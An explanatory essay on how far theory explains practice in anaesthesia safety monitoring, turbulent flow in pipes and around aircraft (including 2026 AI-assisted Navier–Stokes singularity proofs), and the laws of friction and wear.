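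Anaesthetics are dangerous mainly because they suppress breathing and lower blood pressure, and a lack of oxygen damages the brain within minutes. Physiologists understood this long before anyone could explain unconsciousness, and anaesthetists can use it to estimate how long a patient's oxygen will last. A resting adult uses about 250 millilitres of oxygen a minute. Lungs that hold 2.5 litres of ordinary air contain about half a litre of oxygen, enough for two minutes. If the patient first breathes pure oxygen, the same lungs hold over two litres of it, enough for eight or nine minutes. Anaesthetists therefore give oxygen before putting a patient to sleep, so that they have time to fix a problem with the breathing tube.

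That tube should go into the windpipe, but it can enter the oesophagus, which leads to the stomach. In the early 1980s many patients died because their anaesthetists realised this too late. Measuring exhaled carbon dioxide reveals the mistake quickly. The body makes the gas constantly and the blood carries it to the lungs, so a steady amount in each breath means that the tube is in the airway, the lungs are exchanging air and the heart is pumping. If the reading drops to zero, at least one of these is no longer true.

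A pulse oximeter, a clip on the finger, measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Blood changes colour as it loses oxygen, and the device detects the change with red and infrared light. It reacts more slowly than the carbon dioxide monitor when a patient stops breathing, because a patient with a large store of oxygen can go for minutes without a breath before the level in the blood drops.

Engineers removed some errors. From the 1950s manufacturers fitted gas cylinders and anaesthetic machines with matching pins and holes, so that a nitrous oxide cylinder would not fit the oxygen socket. The pins don't protect the patient if someone has filled a cylinder with the wrong gas or crossed two pipes inside a wall, so machines also measure the oxygen they deliver.

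### The Harvard standards

In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published a study for which they asked anaesthetists about mistakes and near misses. Human error accounted for 82% of the preventable incidents. Disconnected breathing tubes and syringe mix-ups were frequent. This approach let anaesthetists learn from far more events than the few that ended in death.

The rising cost of malpractice claims gave Harvard's hospitals another reason to act. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) sets out mandatory rules for nine hospitals. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The rules did not require a pulse oximeter. In October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards, as Eichhorn (1987)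 reported in *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*.

John Eichhorn later reviewed the insurer's records of over a million anaesthetics at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* reports that he found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia, eight of them preventable failures to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one accident happened after the hospitals adopted the standards in mid-1985. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the standards helped. If about a quarter of the operations took place after the change, and the risk had stayed the same, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing at most one accident in that period.

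The standards also came too late to explain most of the fall in deaths from anaesthesia alone, which had already dropped from 357 to 52 per million in the 1970s and 80s. Bainbridge and colleagues suggest better training, drugs, patient selection, blood management and intensive care as possible reasons for this early fall, but the studies they pooled lacked the detail to test any of them. The monitors may have done more to reduce deaths in which anaesthesia was one of several causes, since these more than halved later.

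### What the oximeter trials found

Randomised trials of the pulse oximeter have not shown fewer deaths. In the largest, which *Pulse oximetry* summarises, Moller and colleagues assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter. Those with one had fewer episodes in which the heart muscle ran short of blood, but complications after surgery and deaths in hospital were about equally common in both groups. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of the trials, which found that oximeters reduced low blood oxygen by 33 to 67% but had no significant effect on deaths.

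The trials were far too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. At 34 deaths per million, anaesthesia alone would kill fewer than one in a group of 20,802 patients on average, so even a device that prevented every such death would have made no visible difference. The case for the oximeter therefore depends on physiology. Severe lack of oxygen kills, and the device reveals it while there is still time to act. That is a good reason to use one, but we can't estimate from it how many lives oximeters have saved.

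Rich and poor countries can also be compared, though more roughly. In the 1990s and 2000s, anaesthesia alone killed 25 patients per million in more developed countries and 141 in less developed ones, where Bainbridge and colleagues found no decline over time. Doctors in both groups of countries lacked a theory of anaesthesia, so something else must explain the difference. Staff, equipment and reliable oxygen are likely reasons, although patients in poorer countries also more often need surgery for injuries and advanced disease. Monitoring during operations can't prevent every death in these countries. *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems* (2025) cites a study of African hospitals in which nearly 95% of deaths came after surgery.

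### Harms that the monitors miss

Monitors of breathing and circulation can't show whether a patient is conscious. A patient who has had a muscle relaxant may be awake but unable to move or speak. A British audit in 2014 estimated one report of such awareness per 19,000 general anaesthetics. Devices that analyse the brain's electrical activity give some guidance, but they rely on patterns seen in earlier patients. Their readings can be misleading with ketamine because it does not quieten the brain in the way propofol does.

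Some older patients have trouble with memory or concentration after surgery, and animal studies have raised concern about anaesthetics in infants. As with memory loss after ECT, the lack of a theory makes such harms harder to remove. It also makes better drugs harder to find. Čižmáriková and colleagues report that American regulators approved only three general anaesthetics between 1985 and 2014, and that chemists have developed no new inhaled ones since 1990. They attribute this to economics and general satisfaction with the existing drugs, as well as the lack of a theory.

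## Turbulent flow in pipes and around aircraft

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fluid that flows fast enough. It occurs in most water pipes and in the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's skin. Physicists have long known the equations of fluid motion, but nobody has derived from them a formula for how hard a pump must push water through an ordinary pipe, or for how much drag the air exerts on a wing. Engineers get these numbers from formulas fitted to data, approximate computer models and tests.

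### The equations and the Reynolds number

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, to every small parcel of a fluid. Pressure differences, friction with neighbouring parcels (viscosity) and outside forces such as gravity accelerate each parcel. For liquids, and for air moving well below the speed of sound, a further equation requires as much fluid to enter any region as leaves it. The equations are difficult because a moving fluid carries its own momentum along. This effect appears as velocity multiplied by changes in velocity, so one disturbance can feed another.

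In 1883 the engineer Osborne Reynolds released dye into water flowing through a glass tube. At low speeds the dye formed a straight thread, and at higher speeds the thread broke up and spread across the tube. The change depended on one quantity, now called the Reynolds number, which is the speed times the tube's diameter, divided by the water's viscosity per unit of density.

The Reynolds number is the time viscosity would need to smooth out a disturbance as wide as the pipe, divided by the time the fluid takes to travel one pipe width. Water moving at 2 m/s through a pipe 0.1 m wide travels that distance in 0.05 seconds, while viscosity would need about 10,000 seconds, so the Reynolds number is about 200,000. Flow in a pipe is normally smooth, or laminar, below a Reynolds number of about 2,000 and turbulent above about 4,000.

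Physicists can derive the friction exactly for laminar flow, without fitting anything, but for turbulent flow they can only compute it one case at a time. In 2021 Sergio Pirozzoli and colleagues used a supercomputer to solve the full equations for a smooth pipe at Reynolds numbers up to about 285,000. The friction they computed was within about 2% of the value from a standard formula. The equations therefore seem to be right, but simulating one smooth pipe doesn't give a formula for others. The number of points in such a simulation grows roughly as the Reynolds number to the power 9/4. An airliner's wing has a Reynolds number of around 50 million, 250 times that of the water pipe, so simulating it would take about 250,000 times as many points. Physicists know the equations for turbulent flow but lack an explanatory theory of it, just as engineers know the equations for training neural networks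 but lack a theory that explains them.

### The pipe-friction formula

Engineers calculate the pressure lost along a pipe with the Darcy–Weisbach formula, which dates from the mid-nineteenth century:

pressure drop = f × (length ÷ diameter) × (density × speed² ÷ 2)

The difficulty of turbulent pipe flow lies in the friction factor, f. For laminar flow, f is 64 divided by the Reynolds number, but for turbulent flow engineers have to measure it.

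Johann Nikuradse, working in Göttingen, published the most important measurements in 1933. He glued sand grains of a uniform size to the insides of pipes and measured the friction at many speeds. In laminar flow the sand made no difference. In turbulent flow the rough pipes at first behaved like smooth ones, but as the speed increased, the friction factor f of each pipe rose above that of a smooth pipe, starting with the roughest. Eventually f stopped changing with speed and depended only on the relative roughness, which is the size of the grains divided by the diameter of the pipe.

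Commercial pipes have irregular bumps of many sizes, and their friction changes more gradually. In 1939 the British engineer Cyril Colebrook published a formula for them, based on work with Cedric White:

1 ÷ √f = −2 log₁₀ [ (relative roughness ÷ 3.7) + 2.51 ÷ (Reynolds number × √f) ]

Ludwig Prandtl and Theodore von Kármán had already developed one formula for smooth pipes and another for very rough ones. Colebrook's formula adds their terms inside a single logarithm. No theory required this, but the result fitted the measurements.

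Since f appears on both sides, engineers have to solve the equation by repeated guessing. In 1944 the American engineer Lewis Moody published a chart that let them read f directly. According to Thermopedia, he used Colebrook's formula to calculate friction factors for commercial pipes and plotted them against Reynolds number and relative roughness. The chemical engineer Morrison calls the Moody chart a staple of fluid-flow calculations. Some textbooks use a different friction factor, named after John Fanning, that is a quarter of Darcy's. An engineer who reads one from a chart and puts it into the formula for the other will be wrong by a factor of four.

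### A worked example

Suppose an engineer pumps water at 2 m/s through a new steel pipe 0.1 m wide. The usual roughness value for commercial steel is 0.045 mm, so the relative roughness is 0.00045. The Reynolds number is 200,000. Putting a guess of 0.02 for the friction factor f into the right-hand side of Colebrook's formula gives 0.0185. Putting that back in gives 0.0186, and further rounds hardly change it.

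For 100 m of pipe, the length divided by the diameter is 1,000. Half the density times the speed squared is 2,000 pascals. The pressure drop is therefore 0.0186 × 1,000 × 2,000, or about 37 kilopascals (kPa), a little over a third of atmospheric pressure. If the flow could stay laminar at this speed, the drop would be only 0.64 kPa.

Moody estimated that his chart was accurate to within about 5% for smooth pipes and 10% for rough ones. A 10% error would put the true pressure drop between about 33 and 41 kPa. EngineerExcel's *Moody Chart for Estimating Friction Factors* identifies the roughness value as the main source of error, because published tables disagree about the same material. But because roughness enters the equation through a logarithm, the pressure drop would rise by only 11% if the steel were twice as rough as the engineer assumed.

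EngineerExcel recommends measuring the roughness with an instrument, but this is not enough on its own, because the formula uses the size of Nikuradse's sand grains that would cause the same friction. That size depends on the shape and spacing of the bumps as well as their height. Engineers usually find the size by measuring the friction of a similar pipe.

### Where the formula stops working

Engineers normally use Colebrook's formula for Reynolds numbers between 4,000 and 100 million and relative roughness up to 0.05. It applies to long, straight, round pipes full of an ordinary liquid or gas. At Reynolds numbers between about 2,000 and 4,000, the flow can switch between laminar and turbulent, so no single friction factor is reliable. Careful measurements also differ somewhat from the formula in the range where a pipe stops behaving like a smooth one.

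A pipe's condition can also change from what the engineer assumed. If rust raised the roughness of the steel pipe to 1 mm, the pressure drop would double to about 76 kPa, even without counting the effect of rust narrowing the pipe. Engineers allow for this by choosing a larger pump or a wider pipe, and they can watch for it with a pressure gauge.

More surprisingly, a few parts per million of certain long-chain polymers can cut turbulent friction by more than half. The chemist B. A. Toms reported the effect in the 1940s, and operators of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline have used it since 1979. Nobody could have predicted it from the Moody chart, because the polymers barely change the liquid's density or ordinary viscosity, the only liquid properties in the formula.

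### Averages and the k–epsilon model

One chart is enough for pipes, but not for the air around an aircraft. Engineers seldom need to know every swirl, so they usually calculate the average flow. Reynolds showed how to do this in 1895 by splitting the velocity at each point into an average and a fluctuation. The averaged equations contain new unknowns, because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. For example, if a speed alternates between 1 and 3 m/s, its average is 2 and the square of that average is 4, but the average of the squares, 1 and 9, is 5. The averaged equations contain the average of the squares, which can't be calculated from the average speed alone.

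In three dimensions there are six such unknowns, called Reynolds stresses. Together with the pressure and the three components of average velocity, they make ten unknowns, but there are only four equations. One can derive equations for the stresses, but these contain averages of three fluctuations multiplied together, and the equations for those contain averages of four. However many equations one adds, there are always more unknowns. This is the closure problem, and engineers get around it by guessing a relationship between the stresses and the average flow.

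The usual guess, which goes back to Joseph Boussinesq in 1877, is that turbulence acts like extra viscosity. In the k–epsilon model, which Brian Launder and Brian Spalding published in its standard form in 1974, this extra viscosity equals 0.09 × k² ÷ ε, where k is the energy of the fluctuations and ε (epsilon) is the rate at which they lose energy to heat. Two more equations describe how k and ε change from place to place. The model has five constants.

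| Constant | Value | What it controls | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| C_μ | 0.09 | Size of the extra viscosity | Measured stresses in simple flows |
| C_ε1 | 1.44 | Growth of ε | Adjustment to simple flows |
| C_ε2 | 1.92 | Decline of ε | Decay of turbulence behind a grid |
| σ_k | 1.0 | Spread of k | Adjustment to simple flows |
| σ_ε | 1.3 | Spread of ε | Adjustment to simple flows |

These values are compromises. With C_ε2 at 1.92, the model predicts that the energy of turbulence behind a grid falls as time to the power −1.09, but most experiments give an exponent between about −1.15 and −1.45. The model also predicts the spread of a flat jet fairly well but overestimates that of a round jet by a quarter or more. Engineers can adjust the constants to correct the round jet, but this makes the prediction for the flat jet worse, whereas a true law of turbulence would fit both shapes with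 the same constants.

### Separated flow

Averaged models work best where air follows a surface closely. If a wing tilts too steeply, the air separates from its upper surface, leaving a region of slow, reversed flow. The wing then loses lift, or stalls. Boussinesq's assumption works poorly here because it ties the stresses at each point to the average flow at that point, while the turbulence in a separated region depends on the flow upstream.

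The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) has tested how much this matters by asking many teams to calculate the same flow. At its first drag prediction workshop, in 2001, the teams computed the drag of a model airliner that researchers had already tested in wind tunnels. Michael Hemsch and Joseph Morrison found that the results varied more than ten times as much as designers could accept for an aircraft at cruise. The spread was smaller at the second workshop, in 2003, but finer grids did not reduce it further, so grid errors alone are unlikely to explain the differences. In later workshops the teams' results agreed well near cruising conditions but diverged at steeper angles, where air began to separate near the joint between wing and fuselage.

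The high-lift workshops cover the harder problem of an airliner landing with its flaps and slats out. At the fourth, in 2022, averaged models gave inconsistent answers near maximum lift, and some predicted separation where the wind tunnel showed none. Simulations that calculate the large swirls directly and model only the small ones did better, but they need more computation. A 2014 report for NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, had already identified the difficulty of predicting separated flow as a severe limit on the use of computers in aircraft design.

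### Wind tunnels, flight tests and margins

Designers check their calculations against measurements on scale models. A small model in ordinary air has a much lower Reynolds number than the aircraft, so air may separate from it at a different angle of attack. Some wind tunnels reduce this mismatch by using cold nitrogen under pressure, which is denser and less viscous than air. Designers then use experience with earlier aircraft to correct the results for the remaining difference.

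Test pilots finally measure the real aircraft's stall speed by slowing down at a safe height until the wing stalls. American and European rules require an airliner's landing approach speed to be at least 1.23 times the reference stall speed from these tests. Lift rises with the square of speed, so at that speed the wing could produce about 1.5 times the lift it needs. A stall warning must also begin at least 5% or 5 knots, whichever is greater, above the speed at which the aircraft stalls. These margins protect passengers even if the designers' turbulence model predicted the stall wrongly, because they are based on measured speeds.

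The arrangement works partly because engineers can deliberately cause the failure and recover from it, whereas a doctor cannot give a patient enough paracetamol to cause liver failure and then rely on reversing it.

### Partial theories

In 1941 the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov explained how the energy of turbulence is shared among swirls, or eddies, of different sizes. He supposed that large eddies pass energy to smaller ones at a steady rate until the smallest lose it to viscosity. For eddies of intermediate size, speed should depend only on size and on this energy rate. Only the cube root of their product has the units of speed, so an eddy's speed must be proportional to it. An eddy an eighth as large therefore moves half as fast.

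The same argument gives the −5/3 law for how energy varies with the fineness of the eddies. *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) describes this law as the most widely used feature of such turbulence. Measurements in a tidal channel in the early 1960s supported the law over a wide range of eddy sizes. The law's numerical constant still comes from experiment, and rare, violent bursts of motion depart from the theory. Kolmogorov's theory also does not cover the effect of walls, which cause the friction in a pipe.

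A similar argument gives the average speed of the flow near a wall. Outside the very thin layer in which viscosity dominates, the distance to the wall should be the only length that matters. The average speed then rises with the logarithm of this distance, so each doubling of the distance adds the same amount of speed. That amount depends on the von Kármán constant, which nobody has derived.

Researchers have disagreed about the value of the von Kármán constant for decades. Textbooks long gave 0.40 or 0.41, and the 2 in Colebrook's formula corresponds to 0.41. In 1998 Mark Zagarola and Alexander Smits found 0.436 in a pipe of compressed air at Princeton. Pirozzoli's simulations gave 0.387, and the five k–epsilon constants together imply 0.43. In 2008 Hassan Nagib and Kapil Chauhan argued that the constant differs between pipes, channels and flat surfaces, which would mean it is not universal.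 The choice of value makes little difference within the measured range, but it matters more when engineers extend a formula to a much higher Reynolds number.

Gustavo Gioia and Pinaki Chakraborty connected Kolmogorov's theory with pipe friction in 2006. Friction arises when eddies carry fast fluid towards the wall and slow fluid away from it. They argued that in a rough pipe the eddies that matter are about as large as the bumps on the wall. In Kolmogorov's theory, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size, so the friction factor should be proportional to the cube root of the relative roughness. In a smooth pipe, the smallest eddies matter instead. Their size is proportional to the Reynolds number to the power −3/4, so the friction factor should be proportional to the Reynolds number to the power −1/4. Paul Blasius had found the smooth-pipe rule in 1913 by fitting measurements.

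The theory reproduces the general shape of Nikuradse's curves, but its numerical predictions are less accurate. It predicts that doubling the roughness raises friction by 26% at very high Reynolds numbers. Colebrook's formula gives 28% if the relative roughness goes from 0.01 to 0.02, but only 17% if it goes from 0.00045 to 0.0009, the range of new steel pipes. Researchers also have to take the overall size of the friction factor from measurements.

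The best evidence for the theory linking friction to eddy speeds comes from soap films. Turbulence in a thin film is nearly two-dimensional and can have a different distribution of eddy speeds than turbulence in a pipe. For that distribution, the theory predicts that friction falls as the Reynolds number to the power −1/2. Tuan Tran and colleagues found this exponent in experiments in 2010. A formula fitted to data from ordinary pipes could not have predicted it.

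### Machine-learned turbulence models

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used machine learning to improve averaged models. They take detailed simulations or measurements of a few flows, work out what correction would make a standard model match them, and train a program to predict that correction for other flows. But a correction learned from separated flow may worsen predictions that were already good, so in 2022 NASA asked developers to try each model on several simple flows, including a flat plate, a jet and a hump.

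Chenyu Wu, Shaoguang Zhang and Yufei Zhang addressed this problem in a 2025 paper. They learned a correction from two separated flows, over a hump and over a curved step, and switched it off in the layer where air follows the surface. The corrected model did better than the standard one on hills, an aircraft wing section and simplified cars, none of which were in its training data. A version without the switch did about as well on separated flow but lost accuracy where the air stayed attached.

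This is progress on the kind of flow where older models fail. But the researchers improved the model using existing knowledge of where it was already reliable, and their result is still a fitted correction. Its range of validity depends on the flows they tested, as with the five constants of 1974.

### The singularity proofs of 2026

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow described by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, a point at which the calculated speed becomes infinite. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer.

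On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a proof that singularities can occur if an outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 copies of an AI model working together found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Clay Mathematics Institute welcomed the news in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) and described its process for awarding the prize as "deliberately unhurried".

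The flow in the proof begins at rest and becomes a vortex that spirals inwards and shoots out along its axis. As the vortex shrinks, it spins faster, and its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. Its energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that any flow satisfies the equations if one can choose the force freely, since one can pick the force that balances them. The hard part was to keep this force smooth while the speed grew without limit. The model did this by adding small ripples around the vortex. The ripples' motion supplies the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

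Many mathematicians cared more about a fluid with no outside force acting on it. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three of them soon proved that OpenAI's method could not work without an outside force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that the main problem was still unsolved.

Two months later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, working with AI, proved that the unforced equations can also develop a singularity. Tao (2026) outlines their strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. This proof also has a Lean version. Faisal (2026) notes in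 *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the 79-page paper appeared before its central numerical calculation did.

The two results belong to different lines of work. *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) contrasts flows that repeat their own shape with cascades, in which each layer of swirling fluid makes a smaller and faster layer grow. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the cascade method, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits them with the ideas the September results relied on.

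### Why design practice did not change

These equations stop describing real fluids long before the speed becomes infinite. Duraiswami (2026), in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, estimated what would happen to OpenAI's vortex in a laboratory. Water circling at 1 m/s, 1 cm from the axis, would speed up in roughly inverse proportion to its distance as it moved inwards, reaching about 10 m/s at 1 mm. The pressure at the axis would then have fallen by about one atmosphere, and the water would begin to form bubbles of vapour. Air starting at the same speed and distance would reach the speed of sound at about 0.03 mm, where its compression is no longer negligible. Both distances are thousands of times larger than a molecule.

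Duraiswami wrote before the unforced proof and studied only the forced vortex. But part of the argument applies to any flow whose speed grows without limit, because such a flow must exceed the speed of sound. Both proofs use a version of the equations that assumes the fluid cannot be compressed, which is a bad assumption at such speeds.

Engineers also had no design rule that depended on solutions staying smooth. They had tested Colebrook's formula on pipes and the stall speed on aircraft, and the proofs did not make those measurements any less valid. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, accordingly reassured readers that planes would not fall out of the sky. The opposite result, a proof that every flow stays smooth, would have changed just as little, because an engineer would still have had to look up the friction factor of a steel pipe.

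## Friction and wear

Friction is the force that resists sliding between two surfaces, and wear is the gradual loss of material as they rub. Engineers must allow for both in nearly every machine with moving parts. They use simple laws of friction that are more than 300 years old. Physicists can now explain the most important of these laws, but they usually can't calculate how much friction two given surfaces will produce or how fast the surfaces will wear.

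The main law is that friction is proportional to load, so doubling the force that presses two surfaces together doubles the friction. Friction does not depend on the apparent area of contact, and a brick is as hard to drag on its narrow side as on its broad one. It also hardly changes with sliding speed. An engineer therefore needs only one number for each pair of surfaces, the coefficient of friction, which is the friction divided by the load. If the coefficient is 0.3, dragging a 10 kg crate across a level floor takes a force equal to the weight of 3 kg.

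### From Leonardo to Coulomb

Leonardo da Vinci wrote the earliest known statement of the main law of friction in 1493 or 1494. *Leonardo da Vinci's studies of friction* (Hutchings, 2016) describes how he tried ratios of friction to weight of a half, a third and an eighth before settling on a quarter. He then used this ratio in designs. For a cart carrying 96 pounds, he took the friction at the axle to be 24 pounds. The wheels were 24 times as wide as the axle and acted as levers, so a pull of one pound would move the cart. For a load of 6,000 pounds, he calculated a pull of 62½ pounds. He never published these notes, and they had no influence on later research.

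The French physicist Guillaume Amontons announced the law independently in 1699. He thought that friction was about a third of the load for iron, copper, lead and wood, as long as they were greased (Popova and Popov, 2015, *The research works of Coulomb and Amontons and generalized laws of friction*).

Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, a French military engineer, tested the law much more thoroughly and published his main results in 1785. He varied the materials, load, area, speed, lubricant and humidity, and found that the law was only approximate. In one series of tests, the coefficient fell by almost half when he made the load 35 times as large. Friction also depended on how long the surfaces had been at rest. After two pieces of oak had rested together for a few minutes, starting them moving took about 1.6 times the force needed to keep them moving.

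*Finite-temperature properties of the Frenkel-Kontorova model* (Agarwal and Müser, 2025) points out that Coulomb described friction as independent of speed mainly for metals, although textbooks often present this as his general finding. When wood slid on metal, friction rose by the same amount each time the speed was multiplied by the same factor. Coulomb thought the wood fibres had too little time to straighten between bumps. A twentieth-century formula produces a similar pattern but is based on heat helping molecules jump over barriers. In simulations of a chain of atoms, Agarwal and Müser found that sudden mechanical slips could dominate instead, and they warn that the heat-based formula may match experiments by coincidence.

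Coulomb and others suspected that friction came from bumps on the two surfaces catching on each other. In 1804 the Scottish physicist John Leslie pointed out that pushing one surface up over a bump takes energy, but the surface gives that energy back as it slides down the other side. Rigid bumps alone therefore can't explain a steady loss of energy. Engineers kept using the friction laws, but nobody had a good explanation of why friction is proportional to load until more than two centuries after Amontons.

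### The real area of contact

The breakthrough came when Frank Bowden and David Tabor began to measure how much of two surfaces touches. *The Physics of Rubbing Surfaces* (Bowden, 1944) explained that even carefully polished metal has hills and valleys much larger than a molecule. Two pieces of metal therefore touch only at their highest points. Electric current can cross only where they touch, so Bowden and Tabor could estimate the real contact area from how well the joint conducted. The table gives their estimated areas for crossed steel cylinders and the pressure calculated from each.

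| Load (kg) | Real contact area (mm²) | Average pressure (GPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| 500 | 4.2 | 1.17 |

The load rises 500-fold and the real contact area about 320-fold, so the pressure on that area changes little. Bowden concluded that the steel peaks give way and flatten until they are broad enough to carry the load. Flat steel plates conducted almost equally well whether their area was 0.8 or about 20 cm². Less than a ten-thousandth of the plates' area could be in actual contact.

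These measurements lead to the friction law in two steps. If the peaks flatten until the pressure on them equals the metal's hardness, then

real contact area = load ÷ hardness

At such pressures, the metal at the touching points welds together, and sliding has to break the welds. Under the microscope, Bowden's colleagues saw fragments of copper stuck to steel after a copper block had passed over it. The force needed is

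friction = real contact area × shear strength

where shear strength is the sideways force per unit area that breaks the joints. Putting the two together makes friction equal to the load multiplied by shear strength ÷ hardness. Friction is then proportional to load, and the apparent area does not appear at all.

### Surfaces that spring back

Bowden and Tabor's account depends on peaks that flatten permanently. But parts of a machine may pass over each other millions of times, and their peaks can't keep flattening on every pass. After a while most of them must bend elastically and spring back, which is a problem for the account. When the load on a single round elastic bump is eight times as large, the bump touches a flat surface over only four times the area, so friction should rise more slowly than the load.

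In 1966 James Greenwood and J. B. P. Williamson showed that a large number of elastic bumps could together still produce the law if their heights varied randomly. As the load rises, the existing contacts grow, but shorter bumps also begin to touch, starting with very small areas, so the average contact stays about the same size. Eight times the load therefore produces roughly eight times as many contacts and eight times the contact area. In *The Area of Contact Between Rough Surfaces and Flats*, Greenwood suggested that the friction laws might come from the statistics of roughness, whichever way the material deforms. This would explain why both plastics and metals obey them. The Russian researcher Zhuravlev had already modelled a rough surface as bumps of different heights in *On the question of theoretical justification of the Amontons–Coulomb law for friction* (1940), but few Western researchers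 knew of the work.

The Greenwood–Williamson model treats each bump as independent. *Modeling the surface topography dependence of friction, adhesion, and contact compliance* (2023) identifies this as the model's most critical assumption. On a real solid, pushing down one bump also lowers its neighbours. Real bumps have smaller bumps on them, so the number of bumps depends on the magnification.

In a theory published in 2001, the physicist Bo Persson imagined viewing the contact between surfaces at increasing magnification instead of counting bumps. At low magnification the surfaces seem to touch everywhere. At higher magnification gaps appear, so the remaining contact carries more pressure. Persson calculated how the range of pressures widens as finer roughness comes into view, and how much of the surface loses contact. According to *On the dependency of rubber friction on the normal force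 or load* (2015), the real contact area between elastic solids without adhesion is proportional to the load as long as the real area is below about 30% of the apparent area.

Reproducing this proportionality is an easy test for a theory. *The contact mechanics challenge* (2015) points out that a theory has to get only one number right and usually has several adjustable parameters. Martin Müser therefore set a harder task by publishing the exact shape and properties of a rough surface, calculating the solution on a computer and keeping it secret. Twelve groups responded, using 13 methods to calculate quantities such as the gaps between the surfaces and the sizes of the contact patches, according to Tysoe and Spencer (2017) in *The Contact-Mechanics Challenge completed*. One group 3D-printed the surface and measured its contact area with light, and the result agreed very well with the calculations.

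*Meeting the Contact-Mechanics Challenge* (Müser, Dapp and colleagues, 2017) reports that every entry answered at least some of the questions satisfactorily, though the more precise methods generally needed more computation. This is good evidence that physicists can calculate where two rough surfaces touch if they fully know the surfaces' shape and material properties, but the challenge did not require entrants to predict friction.

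### Why engineers still measure the coefficient

Contact theory explains why friction is proportional to load, but calculating the coefficient also requires the shear strength of the joints. Bowden and Tabor's formula, which divides shear strength by hardness, gives a rough estimate for clean metals. A metal's hardness is about three times the stress at which it yields when stretched, and its shear strength is a little over half that stress, so the coefficient should be about 0.2 for almost any metal. But Bowden measured about 0.7 to 0.8 for copper on steel and about 1 for copper on copper.

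Tabor later explained much of the difference. Pushing sideways on a joint makes it spread, which increases the contact area before the joint breaks. How far it spreads depends on films of oxide, water or grease on the metal, and these vary with the surroundings. Engineers therefore have to measure the coefficient for a particular pair of surfaces under conditions like those in the machine, rather than treat it as a fixed property of a material.

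The coefficient of friction for glass on glass can depend on how rough the surfaces are, a difference that a single looked-up value would miss. *Roughness-controlled Tribocharging Governs Friction in Dry Glass Contacts* (2026) describes an experiment in which three glass balls slid over much smoother glass slides. Friction was proportional to load for every ball, but the coefficient was lower for the rougher balls. The paper links this difference to static electricity from the rubbing, which can pull surfaces together across gaps too wide for other kinds of adhesion.

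Engineers can also use contact theory to design a surface with the friction they want. In 2024 Antoine Aymard and colleagues in France made rubbery surfaces with small round bumps. By choosing the height of each bump, they could set the coefficient of friction or make friction rise with load along an unusual curve. The method works because the researchers know how one bump behaves and can add up the contributions of many. *Automated Discovery of Metainterfaces with Tailored Friction Laws* (2026) is about automating this kind of design.

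### Where the friction laws fail

At very light loads, the attraction between surfaces matters as much as the force pressing them together, so friction doesn't fall to zero when the load does. Adhesive tape, for example, resists sliding even when nobody presses on it. The effect is negligible for a brick but important for the moving parts of microscopic devices.

The law can also fail for ordinary rough surfaces. Weber, Suhina and colleagues (2018), in *Molecular probes reveal deviations from Amontons' law in multi-asperity frictional contacts*, used molecules that glow when two surfaces squeeze them. Friction was proportional to the real contact area, but the area did not grow in proportion to the load. *Static friction coefficient depends on the external pressure and block shape* (2023) describes another exception, in which part of a soft block can slip before the rest, so the force needed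 to start the block moving depends on its shape. The usual explanation of the law assumes that stress is uniform across the contact.

Rubber and other soft materials don't follow the law because they fill in the valleys of the opposite surface. Once most of the surface is touching, more load can't add much contact area, so the coefficient of friction falls. Leonardo noticed something similar with rough cloth, whose fibres bend flat under a heavy weight.

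Lubrication changes friction much more. In the early 1900s the German engineer Richard Stribeck measured friction in oiled bearings at different speeds and loads. Engineers now plot the coefficient of friction against viscosity × speed ÷ load, which gives the Stribeck curve. When this quantity is small, the metal peaks touch through the oil and the coefficient is typically around 0.1. As the speed rises, the moving surface drags in more oil, which separates the surfaces, and the coefficient can fall below 0.01. At still higher speeds it rises again, because shearing the oil takes more force.

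The right-hand side of the curve, where a full film of oil separates the surfaces, does have a theory. Osborne Reynolds derived it in 1886 from the equations of viscous flow. Engineers can use it to calculate the friction and the thickness of the film from the bearing's shape, speed and load, so they can keep the metal surfaces apart without knowing what the friction would be if they touched.

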